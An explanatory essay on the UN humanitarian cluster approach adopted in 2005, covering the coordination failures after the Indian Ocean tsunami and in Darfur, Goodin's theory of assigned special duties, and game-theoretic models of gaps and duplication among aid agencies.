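# The UN humanitarian cluster approach and the assignment of lead responsibility

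## The coordination failures that led to the 2005 reform

The cluster approach is the system that the main international aid organizations use to divide the work of responding to wars and natural disasters. The organizations working in each sector of relief, such as health, shelter, or water and sanitation, form a cluster. One of them, the cluster lead agency, is accountable for whether the response in that sector is adequate, whoever delivers the aid. The heads of the UN relief agencies and their partners agreed on this system in September 2005, after poor responses to the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 and the war in Darfur, in western Sudan.

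Humanitarian organizations share an aim, most are competent, and their staff meet constantly, so their need for a lead is less obvious than it seems. The philosopher Robert Goodin has proposed one reason for it. He argues that special duties are general duties (those everyone has towards everyone, such as helping people in danger) that a society assigns to particular agents so that the duties are carried out better. Whether the clusters support his account depends partly on what was wrong before 2005, because a lead can solve only some problems.

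### Who delivers relief, and why no one commands it

Most international relief comes from three networks. The first is the UN agencies, which include UNHCR (the refugee agency), UNICEF (the children's fund), the World Food Programme (WFP), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). Each has its own mandate and raises its own budget. The second is the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which consists of national societies, their international federation (IFRC) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works mainly in armed conflicts. The third is non-governmental organizations (NGOs), which range from Oxfam and Save the Children to groups with a handful of staff. The International Organization for Migration (IOM) was not part of any of the three in 2005.

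ICVA, an international association of NGOs, wrote in its newsletter *Talk Back* (2005) that NGOs in the field hold most of the operational capacity. It added that someone could found a shelter NGO today and be building houses in a disaster zone two days later, and that any inventory of who can build what would therefore be out of date within 72 hours.

The legal framework for UN humanitarian coordination is resolution 46/182, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1991. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) traces the resolution to the Gulf War, when UN agencies helped displaced people without coordination and duplicated one another's efforts. The resolution gave the government of the affected country the primary role in organizing relief on its territory and made its consent the normal condition for foreign aid. It created the post of Emergency Relief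 Coordinator (ERC) to monitor all emergencies, organize joint needs assessments and negotiate access. It also created the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which the ERC chairs and which brings together UN agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, the IOM and NGO networks. It provided for a $50 million fund from which agencies could borrow in the first days of an emergency, and for joint appeals to donors within a week. OCHA, which the ERC heads, grew out of the secretariat that the Assembly attached to the post.

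The General Assembly gave the Emergency Relief Coordinator (ERC) no authority over the agencies. The ERC must work with them "in full respect of their mandates", and so can ask WHO or UNICEF to send a team but cannot order them to. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC) decides by consensus, and its decisions are not binding. *Humanitarian Response Review* (Adinolfi, Bassiouni and colleagues, 2005), the inquiry behind the cluster reform, considered this a weakness that had limited the IASC's influence. The Assembly left the Secretary-General to arrange who should do what in an emergency.

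The same problem existed within each country. A Humanitarian Coordinator is the UN official responsible for coordinating the international response there. In 2005 there were 21, and the post was usually a second job for the UN's Resident Coordinator, who worked mainly on development. The heads of the agencies' country offices could agree to a plan in the Coordinator's meetings and then refer it to their headquarters for the real decision. Adinolfi and colleagues concluded that coordination depended too much on the Coordinator's personal qualities and diplomatic skill. Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues (2007) argued in *Cluster Approach Evaluation* that the problem was structural, because nobody is accountable for being present in a crisis or performing well there when autonomous organizations each depend on voluntary contributions.

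The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement had already settled who leads its own relief operations. Under its Seville Agreement, the ICRC leads in armed conflict. After a natural disaster the national society leads, and the IFRC takes over if the national society cannot cope. Among the UN agencies and NGOs, lead roles were only partly settled. UNICEF was regarded as the traditional lead for water, WFP led on food aid, and UNHCR had tried a broader lead role in the mid-1990s that won little support from other organizations.

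### Information, capacity and allocation

People in need can go without help for different reasons. In a failure of information, the organizations that could help do not know about them, or each wrongly believes that another is already there. The remedy is a better survey or a shared register. In a failure of capacity, everyone knows about the need, but nobody has the staff, goods, money or permission to get in. In a failure of allocation, organizations know about the need and are able to help, but none does because none of them is responsible for the task. Allocation also fails when several organizations take up the same task while a neighbouring task waits.

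A gap is a need that some organization could have met but none did. Duplication is two or more organizations meeting the same need when fewer would have been enough. Aid officials often use "gap" more loosely for any shortfall, including those no one had the means to prevent. The difference matters because naming a lead organization directly fixes only bad allocation of work among organizations. A lead may also have reason to survey needs and build up stocks, but it cannot make donors pay or armies open a road.

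### The tsunami: plenty of money, badly distributed

The tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean. ALNAP, a network that studies the performance of aid organizations, called the scale of the funds that followed overwhelming in its 2007 review, *Proportion and distortion in humanitarian assistance*. In the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition's 2006 synthesis report, Telford and Cosgrave argued for finding ways to divert money from the most heavily funded disasters to neglected ones. An evaluation summary for the Disasters Emergency Committee, a body of British charities, had made the same case in 2005. Lack of money therefore explains little of what went wrong in the affected coastal areas.

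Housing in Aceh, the Indonesian province at the northern tip of Sumatra, is the most concrete case. When ICVA looked at it nine months after the tsunami, the main problems concerned who would build, when, where, and what type of house, and had little to do with supplies of tents or plastic sheeting. The problems stemmed from questions that, in ICVA's view, come up in every disaster and that shelter organizations had never dealt with properly: who owns the land, whether to build temporary or permanent homes, and what local custom requires. Much of this is allocation, and a lead agency could get builders to agree on who takes which village, but it could not settle land titles.

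Crowding can also do harm. Adinolfi and colleagues found that the use of urban search and rescue teams, which dig survivors out of collapsed buildings, was becoming increasingly dysfunctional in disasters generally, because a massive number of teams arrived and many of their members had no training for humanitarian work. They judged that the established teams, working under an international advisory group, coordinated themselves well and were numerous enough, and they advised the IASC to support new teams only very selectively. Even with enough teams and a working coordination body, the sector drew more helpers than it could use, presumably because nothing stopped governments from sending more.

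The extent of duplication after the tsunami is less certain than later accounts suggest. The Food Security Cluster's *Humanitarian Reform and the Cluster Approach*, a chapter of a handbook for aid workers, says the 2005 inquiry found fragmented responses and duplicated efforts. But the inquiry's own summary of findings focuses on too few trained staff, weak preparation and sectors for which no organization was clearly responsible. Adinolfi and colleagues also cited the tsunami response, along with those in Darfur and after the earthquake at Bam in Iran, as an example of weak camp management. The tsunami response had more money than it could easily spend but still neglected this basic task, which is roughly what one would expect if every organization picks its own work.

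### Darfur: work that belonged to no one

War broke out in Darfur in 2003 between rebel groups and the Sudanese government with its allied militias, driving more than a million people from their homes. Jan Egeland, then the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator (ERC), described the relief effort in *Towards a stronger humanitarian response system*, in Forced Migration Review. The Sudanese government lifted most of its restrictions on access in May 2004, but aid did not rise at once because donors' money came late. The shortfall did not narrow substantially until September, and in the meantime more than one million displaced people waited for basic assistance. Once funded, organizations quickly built up a staff of some 12,000, and death rates fell below the emergency threshold.

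On this account, the response was held back first by a lack of access and then by a lack of money, and dividing sectors among agencies would not have brought the donors' money sooner. But Egeland also saw a weakness in how agencies shared responsibility for displaced people. UNHCR has a mandate to help refugees, who have fled across a border, but in 2004 no agency had a mandate to help internally displaced people, who have fled within their own country. The agencies had instead agreed on a "collaborative approach", in which they shared responsibility for the internally displaced under the Humanitarian Coordinator. Egeland said that agencies were often reluctant to take on work for the displaced that fell outside their core mandates. Adinolfi and colleagues found that the arrangement depended on goodwill and that no organization was accountable for results in the sectors where displaced people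 were most exposed.

Camp management shows how coordination failed. It involves choosing and laying out a site, negotiating with the authorities and the residents, and making sure that food, water, health care and schooling all reach the same place. Only 29 per cent of the organizations that Adinolfi and colleagues surveyed took part in it. The others felt they knew too little about local culture and expectations, feared for the safety of their staff, or thought the government and local organizations were better placed to do it. Each reason is fair for a single organization, but when nearly all organizations act on such reasons, the camp has no manager. The reviewers found NGOs on site responsible for activities beyond their competence.

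Sixty-eight per cent of organizations claimed to work in protection, which covers efforts to shield people from violence and abuse and to uphold their rights, but many seem to have counted their mere presence in a conflict area. Apart from bodies with a protection mandate, such as UNHCR, UNICEF and the ICRC, few employed full-time protection officers. An outsider could easily have concluded from the reported figure that the sector was well covered. The reviewers pointed to the many instances of gender-based violence in Darfur and to a general vagueness about who was supposed to do what. Protection therefore suffered from a shortage of specialists and bad information about that shortage, as well as the lack of a responsible organization.

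Both accounts have limits. Egeland was arguing for a reform he had started, and the reviewers relied largely on what organizations told them about themselves. But Egeland and the reviewers agree that no organization was responsible for some sectors, and the organizations had little to gain by admitting this.

### The Humanitarian Response Review

Egeland had lost patience by November 2004. ICVA reported that when he met an IASC working group that month, he did not contradict the image of an ERC at a world map and control panel, sending agencies where needs were greatest. He instead commissioned the Humanitarian Response Review, which four consultants carried out between February and June 2005. They were Costanza Adinolfi, former head of the European Commission's humanitarian aid department; David Bassiouni, the UN's first Humanitarian Coordinator; Halvor Fossum Lauritzsen of the Norwegian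 Red Cross; and Howard Roy Williams, former head of the US government's office for foreign disasters. They used questionnaires, interviews, seminars and earlier evaluations, looking most closely at Sudan, Chad, Afghanistan, Indonesia and the drought in southern Africa.

The Humanitarian Response Review acknowledged gaps in its coverage. It described the UN agencies fairly well, but it did not map the NGOs or the Red Cross and Red Crescent as a whole, left out local and national capacity, and learned the views of aid recipients only at second hand. ICVA was more critical, noting that few international NGOs had answered the questionnaire, one large NGO family had refused to take part, and the only trip to look at capacity on the ground was to a meeting in Nairobi. If NGOs do hold most of the capacity, the review's best information was about the smaller part of the system.

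The General Assembly called for a central register of relief supplies and personnel in 1991. A stock register existed by 2005, but only about 60 per cent of organizations could account for their stock, and fewer than half had entered it in a central register.

About 60 per cent of organizations claimed they could respond to water and sanitation emergencies, while about 40 per cent took part in such responses. The gap alone proves little, because an organization can have capacity without using it. But the reviewers attributed it to a shortage of professional staff, incompatible equipment, and stocks that sometimes amounted to one or two water tanks. All but one of the UN agencies relied on volunteers from their own staff for emergency postings, and organizations often recruited from one another, so adding up their rosters would have overstated the number of people available.

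Camp management and protection were clear cases of sectors without an assigned lead. Water was more difficult because UNICEF was already recognized as the lead, and this had not been enough. The reviewers reported a widespread perception that UNICEF had not always filled the role at the expected level, and they urged the IASC either to strengthen the agency's role or to choose another lead quickly.

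One of the 36 main recommendations was that the IASC assign lead organizations in the sectors, especially for displaced people, and develop clusters in all priority sectors. The reviewers put benchmarks for measuring performance first. They also wanted better selection and training of Humanitarian Coordinators, more money for preparation, a larger emergency fund, and IASC decisions that would bind its members in situations agreed on in advance. Egeland took up the assignment of lead organizations at once and, by ICVA's account, put off benchmarks and Humanitarian Coordinators until later in the year. ICVA suspected that he was putting a "band-aid" on a symptom. It thought there were already enough meetings, and that organizations lacked joint analysis of needs and joint decisions about priorities.

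### The decision of September 2005

The heads of the IASC organizations met on 12 September 2005 and named leads for nine sectors. In its outcome statement, the IASC (2005) made each lead accountable for an adequate and predictable response in its sector. Each lead also became the sector's "provider of last resort", which meant it had to do its utmost to fill critical gaps that no one else filled.

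| Sector | Lead named in September 2005 | What Adinolfi and colleagues had found there |
|---|---|---|
| Camp coordination and management | UNHCR, for people displaced by conflict | No clear sense of ownership |
| Emergency shelter | UNHCR, for people displaced by conflict | Low stocks; 32 per cent of organizations taking part |
| Protection | UNHCR, for people displaced by conflict | Weak capacity, vague roles |
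| Water and sanitation | UNICEF | Claimed capacity well above actual capacity |
| Nutrition | UNICEF | Unclear mix of capacity, few operators |
| Health | WHO | Mostly acceptable; trained staff slow to arrive |
| Logistics | WFP | Trouble with customs and transport; stock register little used |
| Emergency telecommunications | OCHA overall, UNICEF for data, WFP for security communications | Small stocks; some reluctance to join shared networks |
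| Early recovery (restoring livelihoods and services during relief) | UNDP | Not reviewed as a separate sector |

The list of clusters is longer than the Review's list of weak sectors, as Stoddard and colleagues noted. It leaves out food aid and refugees, because WFP and UNHCR already led on them, and education, which had to wait. The oddest omission is that the IASC named no lead for camps, shelter or protection in natural disasters, even though one of the two crises that had prompted the reform was a natural disaster and the response in Aceh had struggled with shelter. The IFRC and IOM were still considering whether to take on parts of this work, and the IASC later changed the list.

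The UN agencies made the commitments when the leads were assigned, and the other IASC organizations merely "noted" the division of leads among those agencies. ICVA complained that the UN had cut up the pie and then invited the rest to eat or watch. UNHCR's *Discussions and Outcomes of the IASC Meetings in New York* (2005) gives a friendlier account, with common ground on what a lead should do, but it also records that NGOs and the Red Cross and Red Crescent insisted on their autonomy. The ICRC never joined the clusters and, according to the United Nations' *Report on Implementation of Global Cluster Capacity-Building*, chose to coordinate with them from outside. A lead could therefore be accountable for a whole sector without being able to instruct most of the organizations in it, much as the ERC could not instruct the agencies.

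The IASC planned to introduce the cluster approach in 2006, starting with two or three major new emergencies, and to review the results after two years. By then the same reform had also turned the UN's small loan fund into a much larger one that could also make grants, for which 450 million dollars was planned, and had set out to improve the choice and training of Humanitarian Coordinators. Any improvement after 2005 therefore has at least three possible causes.

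## Why informed organizations with the same aim can still leave gaps

The gaps of 2004 arose among organizations that knew little about one another's capacity and were often reluctant to work outside their mandates. Better surveys and more goodwill might have closed these gaps, so they do not on their own show that aid organizations need leads. Goodin's account of special duties gives a reason to think leads would still be needed. Some of his reasons for making particular agents responsible apply only when people lack knowledge, but others apply even when agents know all the relevant facts and want the same thing.

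### Goodin's account of special duties

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, asked whether states owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners. The rival accounts he discusses treat special duties, such as those of doctors to their patients, as having at least some moral force of their own. Goodin denies this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has general duties, such as the duty to save people who are drowning.
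2. A general duty often leaves open who should act.
3. Many of the tasks that general duties call for go better if particular agents take charge of particular parts.
4. Where that is so, the community should allot the parts. A special duty is a share of a general duty, allotted in this way.
5. A special duty therefore takes all its moral force from the general duty behind it, and gives way when it stops serving that duty.

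Goodin's main example is a beach. If only one person is near enough to save a drowning swimmer, it is clear who should act, but if hundreds are watching and none is clearly closer, stronger or related to the swimmer, the circumstances don't determine who should. If they all run in, they will get in one another's way, and several people may drown instead of one. A lifeguard solves the problem because the community has appointed her in advance. Her strength as a swimmer is a reason to appoint her, but her special duty comes from the appointment. Goodin uses this example to make an unusual argument for putting lifeguards on crowded beaches. More people get into difficulty there, but there are also more would-be rescuers to obstruct each other.

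In Goodin's hospital example, every doctor could give an equal, small amount of time to every patient, and nominally nobody would go without care. But patients do better when each has a particular doctor. Although some doctors are better than others, so it matters which one a patient gets, Goodin thinks that "any one is better than all at once".

An assignment has to settle who is responsible and for what. Goodin cares less about how it comes about, and notes that people are mostly assigned to states through historical accident and convention. If an assignment turns out badly, the community should change it, but "at another level, and in another forum". During a rescue, bystanders should not interfere with the lifeguard unless she is plainly and grossly incompetent. Goodin also thinks that agents who receive responsibilities should receive the resources to carry them out, and he adds back-up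 duties for cases where the assigned agent fails.

The idea that special duties come from assignment is hard to accept for families, since few people regard a mother's duty to her child as an administrative device. Goodin allows that the arguments for partiality are strongest where the ties are personal. Aid organizations are an easier case because UNICEF, for example, has no personal tie to pumps and latrines. Any special duty it has to see to water and sanitation must therefore come from something like an assignment.

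### Which of his reasons survive full information

Goodin gives several reasons why assigned responsibility works better. Rescuers who all act at once obstruct one another. People do better work when they specialize. Nobody can take in enough information about many cases. And some processes, such as a trial, work only if each person has a champion. To see which of these reasons depend on ignorance, suppose that every organization knows where the needs are, what each organization can do, and that they all want to help as many people as possible. Each also knows that the others know this. But none of them knows in advance what the others will decide, because that depends on what the others expect it to decide.

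Obstruction can still occur when everyone is informed and has the same aim. The people on the beach may know exactly where the swimmer is and how well each of them swims, and still not know who should go in. More information helps only if it reveals a difference between them, such as one being closer to the swimmer.

Some specialization would remain even if every organization knew all the facts, because a logistician would still lack a surgeon's skills. But once people have different skills and everyone knows who has which, it is clear who should act, and appointing a lead adds little. An appointment matters earlier, when several equally able organizations have to decide which of them will train camp managers. If each decides alone, they may all do it, or none may.

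If every organization is fully informed, limits on handling information no longer matter, and neither does most of the reason for giving a patient one regular doctor in the hospital example. A doctor who sees the same patient every day notices things that ten doctors with a tenth of the time each would miss. If all ten already knew everything about him, any of them could take over at any point, and they would only have to settle which of them goes to him tonight.

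The need for a champion also mostly disappears. A defendant needs a lawyer because the court does not know what happened, and a relief sector likewise needs someone to argue for its share of the money only while donors cannot see how it compares with other sectors. Goodin also has in mind a child's need for a particular adult, which would remain however much the adult knew, but relief work has few needs like that.

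Goodin himself later relied on the limits of information in his 1995 book on utilitarianism. As Murakami (2025) reconstructs the argument in *ロバート・グッディンの功利主義的責任論*, a Japanese study of Goodin's theory of responsibility, each person holds only part of the relevant information, so people who each work out the best act for themselves cooperate badly. Public rules coordinate them better, because rules are easy to teach, remember and apply. This is probably the more important argument in practice, given how little the organizations of 2005 knew about one another. But it leaves open whether they would still need coordinating if they had all the information, and the problem of obstruction suggests that they would.

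### Two agencies and two camps

Camp A has 1,000 people and camp B has 600. Two agencies can each supply one camp of their choice. Both know all this and want to reach as many people as possible, but they cannot talk before they set off.

If both agencies follow the instruction "go where need is greatest," both go to A, where one would have been enough. They serve 1,000 people and B gets nothing, whereas they would serve all 1,600 if they split up. A more accurate count of the camps would not help, because neither agency is mistaken about the facts. "Go to B" is worse, since they would then serve only 600. Any rule that names a single camp sends both agencies to it.

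Without a way to tell themselves apart, the best they can do is to randomize. Suppose each goes to A with probability p, independently of the other. Somebody reaches A unless both go to B, which happens with probability (1 − p)². Somebody reaches B unless both go to A, which happens with probability p². On average they serve

1,000 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 600 × (1 − p²) = 600 + 2,000p − 1,600p² people.

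This average is highest when its slope, 2,000 − 3,200p, is zero, which gives p = 0.625 and an average of 600 + 1,250 − 625 = 1,225 people. That is 225 more than if both agencies went to A and 375 fewer than if they went to different camps. Both agencies go to A 39 per cent of the time and both go to B 14 per cent of the time, so in more than half of all cases one camp gets two convoys and the other gets none. Neither agency can raise the average by changing only its own rule, because it adds 375 people on average whichever camp it picks (1,000 × 0.375 at A, or 600 × 0.625 at B).

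If someone decides beforehand which agency takes the larger camp, the two agencies together serve 1,600 people every time. Either agency will do, even if it is no better informed or staffed than the other. Goodin allows for this when he says that the principle for picking out the responsible agent is often largely arbitrary.

The result depends on each agency serving whole camps. If both agencies could split their supplies evenly between the two camps, and the halves added up, they could follow the same rule and reach everyone. Relief is seldom that easy to divide, because an agency needs a permit, a warehouse and a team at every site.

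The problem also depends on the agencies having no way to tell themselves apart, and real agencies have names. Both might reason that the agency whose name comes first alphabetically should take A. That works only if each expects the other to use the same rule, rather than size or order of arrival. A rule that both agencies know both will follow is already an assignment, even if it is unofficial. Agents that are alike in every respect, such as copies of one AI model, would have less to base such a rule on.

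### One task and many agencies

Suppose any one of n agencies could do a single task, such as managing a camp. Each agency's team could do a tenth as much good elsewhere, so only one agency should send a team.

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) introduced a game of this kind, in which everyone enjoys a good once one player makes the sacrifice needed to provide it. He connected it with what the psychologists Darley and Latané had called diffusion of responsibility, in which bystanders at an emergency each leave it to the others to help. Diekmann's players have an incentive to free-ride because each would rather someone else made the sacrifice. Agencies that care only about the total good, and do not mind who makes the sacrifice, face the same calculation.

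Suppose each of n agencies stays away with probability q, the task is worth 1, and going costs 0.1. An agency that goes adds 1 if none of the other n − 1 agencies goes, which has probability qⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise adds nothing. Every agency would do better by going if qⁿ⁻¹ were above 0.1, and by staying away if it were below 0.1. So they can all follow the same rule, with none having a reason to depart from it, only if qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.1. Game theorists call this a symmetric equilibrium. It gives q = 0.1^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody goes is qⁿ = 0.1^(n/(n−1)).

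It is also the best single rule that agencies with a shared aim could all follow. The average value of the outcome after costs is 1 − qⁿ − 0.1n(1 − q), which is highest at the same q.

| Agencies able to act | Chance that a given agency stays away | Chance that nobody goes | Average number that go | Average value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.0% | 1.8 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2% | 2.1 | 0.76 |
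| 5 | 56% | 5.6% | 2.2 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 98% | 9.8% | 2.3 | 0.67 |

An agency assigned the task would go every time, giving a value of 0.9. If none is assigned, ten agencies leave a gap in 7.7 per cent of cases, duplicate the work in about 70 per cent, and send exactly one team in the remaining 23 per cent. The same decision rule produces both the gaps and the duplication. Adding capable agencies makes the outcome worse, because each has more reason to expect another to go.

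With n agencies, there are also n equilibria in which one agency goes and the others do not. Diekmann (1993) observes that players usually cannot reach these without coordination, and assigning the job to one agency selects one of them.

Gaps can remain even if a coordinator collects offers and sends only one of the agencies that volunteer. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that with players like Diekmann's, larger groups still fail more often when only one volunteer has to act. Agencies that cared only about the total good done would have no reason to hold back, so all of them would offer and the coordinator would choose. Actual aid agencies raise their own budgets and want to do good with them, so they presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

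Real groups often do better than the model predicts. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke point to empirical studies in which group size had a positive effect, and *Let George Do It*, another paper on the volunteer's dilemma, remarks that large groups which have overcome free-riding are not hard to find. The model leaves out the habits, roles and people everyone looks to that most groups have. It also attributes gaps and duplication to chance, although some work attracts more helpers than other work. Search-and-rescue teams, for example, were crowding into disasters at a time when few organizations would take on camp management. Still, the model shows that gaps can occur even when organizations are neither selfish nor ignorant.

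### The dispute over perfectly informed utilitarians

Both examples assume that the agencies cannot reason their way to a division of the work. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether perfectly rational and well-meaning agents could do so. In 1967 D. H. Hodgson claimed that a society of perfect act-utilitarians, who judge each act by its consequences alone, would do badly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* sets out the argument. Telling the truth does good only if the listener expects the truth. The listener has reason to expect it only if he thinks the speaker has reason to tell it, and she has reason to tell it only if she thinks he expects it. Each one's reason depends on the other's, so neither has a reason to begin, and they lose the benefits of communication.

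David Lewis replied in 1972. According to his abstract on PhilArchive, Hodgson had tacitly allowed his utilitarians only the premises he stipulated. People who know more, such as what speakers have usually done, may be able to break the circle. A defender of Hodgson can answer that past behaviour is a guide only if there is a reason for it to continue, which is the point in doubt. A similar disagreement concerns the Hi-Lo game, in which two players do well if both choose "high", less well if both choose "low", and badly if they differ. Sugden attributes this game to Hodgson in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, and recounts that Gauthier argued in 1975 that ordinary individual rationality is enough for success in it, while Hodgson and the economist Thomas Schelling thought it was not.

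Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, illustrates the problem with two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. If both push, the world is worth 10. If neither does, it is worth 6, and if only one does, it is worth 0. When both push, each has done the best he could given what the other did. The same is true when neither pushes, because either one pushing alone would reduce the value from 6 to 0. Both agents can therefore do what act-utilitarianism requires and still end up with 6 instead of 10. Regan concludes that universal compliance with act-utilitarianism is necessary for the best result but does not guarantee it.

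J. L. Mackie, defending act-utilitarianism, held that rational agents who knew of each other's goodwill would obviously pick the best combination of actions. Regan agrees that it is in some sense obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push. But he objects that the act-utilitarian principle doesn't make it obvious, since under that principle Whiff should not push if Poof, for whatever reason, does not.

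Another defence appeals to symmetry. Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so the principle must require the same of both, and then clearly both should push. Regan replied by changing the payoffs to 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Agents who must act alike should now both push, for 3, but the best result requires them to act differently. (If they may randomize, each should push with probability 0.8, which averages 3.2.) The case of the two camps has the same structure. Even someone who finds the Hi-Lo game easy has no similar reason to say which agency should take camp A, so this part of the case for assignment does not depend on whether Hodgson or Lewis was right.

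Under Regan's remedy, co-operative utilitarianism, an agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then does his part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. Regan offers a proof that no theory of the simpler form "do the act which..." can guarantee its followers the best result they could achieve as a group. His procedure is close to how a cluster works. But when two plans are equally good, as they are with the camps, the cooperators still have to settle on one.

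Regan also discusses how counting one's share of the credit can cause trouble even when everyone is informed. Suppose Jones could do 1 unit of good elsewhere, or join a project that is worth 110, needs 60 people and already has 99. His share would be 110/100, or 1.1, so he joins, which adds nothing. Now suppose the project is worth 50, needs 60 people and has 59. His share would be 50/60, about 0.83, so he stays away and the whole 50 is lost. An aid organization that judged itself by its share of the people reached, which is a natural thing to report to donors, would duplicate work in the first case and leave a gap in the second.

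Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, dropped a different assumption, that everyone wants the same thing. He argued that morally perfect people would still need a government, meaning a body with the power to enforce its decisions, because they can disagree about how a principle applies to a case and some of them rank other values above reaching agreement. His conclusion contradicts James Madison's statement that no government would be necessary if men were angels.

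No cluster lead can enforce its assignments, so it matters how closely aid organizations resemble Kavka's angels. Agencies that want the same thing need no enforcement, because once one is on its way to camp A, the other does best by going to camp B. But telling an NGO who leads may not be enough if it values its independence from the UN more than a tidy division of labour. This may be why the ICRC chose to coordinate with the clusters from outside.

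### The objection that agencies can talk

An obvious objection is that agencies can talk to each other. Two informed agencies would quickly agree by phone on which of two camps each should supply, and ten could divide up the work in a meeting.

That is true, but the call ends in an assignment. "You take A and we'll take B" gives each agency a special duty that it did not have before, and if one of them fails to turn up, the people in its camp have a complaint against that agency in particular. This is consistent with Goodin's account, which leaves open how assignments come about. *The Transfer of Duties* (Collins and Lawford-Smith 2016) works through a larger case. An earthquake leaves ten people destitute in a poor community of a hundred, and none of the other ninety can do much alone. Each signals that she will help set up a body to act for them if the others will too. They choose a board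 of five and agree to follow its decisions, and the board assigns tasks, such as housing two victims or baking ten loaves. The community organizes its response by talking, but it does so by setting up a board with the authority to assign roles.

Talks can also end without anyone being assigned responsibility, as they did in Darfur under the "collaborative approach". They can fail, too, when agents rank their values differently. Kavka considers whether his angels would agree to binding arbitration. He thinks those who value something else more than agreement would refuse to promise, or would break the promise once something more important to them was at stake. If somebody enforced the rulings, that would amount to a government.

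Agencies still need assignments despite this objection, but it raises doubts about standing ones, which are made before an emergency. One advantage of standing assignments is speed. Suppose the emergency with the two camps lasts 30 days and the agencies need three days to agree. They then serve 1,600 people for 27 days, providing 43,200 person-days of relief. With a standing assignment, they start at once and provide 48,000.

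Preparation probably matters more, because meetings held during an emergency can't produce trained camp managers or a warehouse of pumps. In 2005, more discussion would not have added to the supplies of the organizations that had only a water tank or two in store. An organization that knows years ahead that it will be responsible for water has a reason to train people and build up stock, if someone pays for it, and other organizations have a reason to prepare for something else.

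A standing assignment also saves agencies from having to agree again and again. Agencies that meet on Monday may divide up a town, but an NGO that arrives on Wednesday will have missed the meeting. If everyone knows in advance who leads on shelter, the newcomer at least knows whom to ask.

A standing assignment can be wrong for a particular emergency. For example, the agency assigned to camp B may be unable to get a permit to go there when the other agency could. If the agencies stick to the plan regardless, 600 people go without for 30 days, a loss of 18,000 person-days. Since the standing assignment saves 4,800 person-days of delay, it is better on average only if it is wrong in fewer than about 27 per cent of emergencies. The agencies can do better by starting from the standing assignment and using the first three days to correct it, which reduces the loss from a bad assignment to 1,800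 person-days. But if any agency may reopen the plan at any moment, the others cannot rely on it, and the time it would have saved is lost. This is a reason for Goodin's insistence that people reconsider assignments in a separate forum and not in the middle of a rescue.

Lopez, a lifeguard at Hallandale Beach, Florida, had a rigid assignment of this kind. In 2012 he ran to help a swimmer in difficulty outside the stretch that his employer, a private company, had a contract to guard. The swimmer survived, but the company fired Lopez, citing its possible liability. According to the National High School Ethics Bowl's discussion case, another lifeguard had taken over his post, three colleagues resigned in protest, and the company fired two more for saying they would have done the same. After a national outcry, the company offered the lifeguards their jobs back. It accepted that Lopez had not left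 his own zone unprotected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Florida's lauded, let-go lifeguard* (2012).

On Goodin's account, the company was wrong to put the zones ahead of their purpose, which is to get help to drowning people. Lopez's own zone was covered, so he had no reason to stay in it. The company would have had a better case if nobody had covered for him, because the bathers in his zone were relying on him. But its stated worry was liability beyond its contract. Aid organizations also have contracts and donors, and one that is responsible for a single sector can come to treat needs outside that sector as not its concern.

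## What a cluster lead is responsible for

When the heads of the IASC organizations created the role of cluster lead in September 2005, they decided that a lead "will not carry out all of the activities itself" but must ensure that the sector's work gets done. The IASC's *Questions and Answers on the Cluster Approach Implementation Issues* (2006), which OCHA prepared mainly to answer donors, quotes the decision. Ensuring that the work gets done is difficult because most of the organizations that do it are free to ignore the lead.

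### What the role is and is not

The IASC's *Guidance Note on Using the Cluster Approach to Strengthen Humanitarian Response* (2006) weakened the 2005 commitment to an adequate and predictable response. In it, the IASC accepted that a country lead cannot be accountable for how every organization in the sector performs. The lead is accountable, as far as possible, for coordination, preparedness and strategic planning.

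Suppose a river floods a district of 40,000 people and contaminates the wells. Under the 2005 wording, the water lead has failed if thousands of people are still drinking from the river a month later. Under the 2006 wording, it has failed if it never called the water organizations together or never made a plan with them. The later wording is fairer to an agency that cannot give orders, but it is also easier to satisfy, because the lead can hold meetings and make plans while people still lack clean water.

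In practice a lead has to find out what people need, get organizations to agree on who will do what, and check that they do it.

A cluster lead has no authority to command other organizations, and no legal mandate like the one states gave UNHCR for refugees. The IASC does not set up clusters in refugee emergencies. The IASC organizations assign lead roles by agreement and can reassign them. From 2005, UNHCR led the shelter and camp management clusters for people displaced by conflict. The IASC has since combined the two clusters, and in January 2026 the global lead passed to the IFRC and IOM (UNHCR, 2026).

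Goodin expects a community to reassign a responsibility when the existing assignment works badly, but *The Humanitarian Reset* (Chaiban and Waaijman, 2025) attributed the pressure for change in this case to acute funding cuts. As co-chairs of an IASC policy group, Ted Chaiban of UNICEF and Gabriella Waaijman of Save the Children wrote this proposal to reduce the number of clusters.

Cluster leads share the delivery of aid with many other organizations. The clusters coordinated more than 19,000 organizations in 2024, and OCHA counted 77 per cent of their members as NGOs and 7 per cent as UN agencies. Where the government runs the relief effort, a ministry may lead the whole water sector, and the cluster lead then organizes only the international organizations and connects them with the ministry.

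The IASC's *Reference Module for Cluster Coordination at the Country Level* (2012), the manual for country teams, requires leads to run their clusters in a way that "goes beyond simply sharing information". Organizations can tell one another where they are trucking water and still all deliver to the same places.

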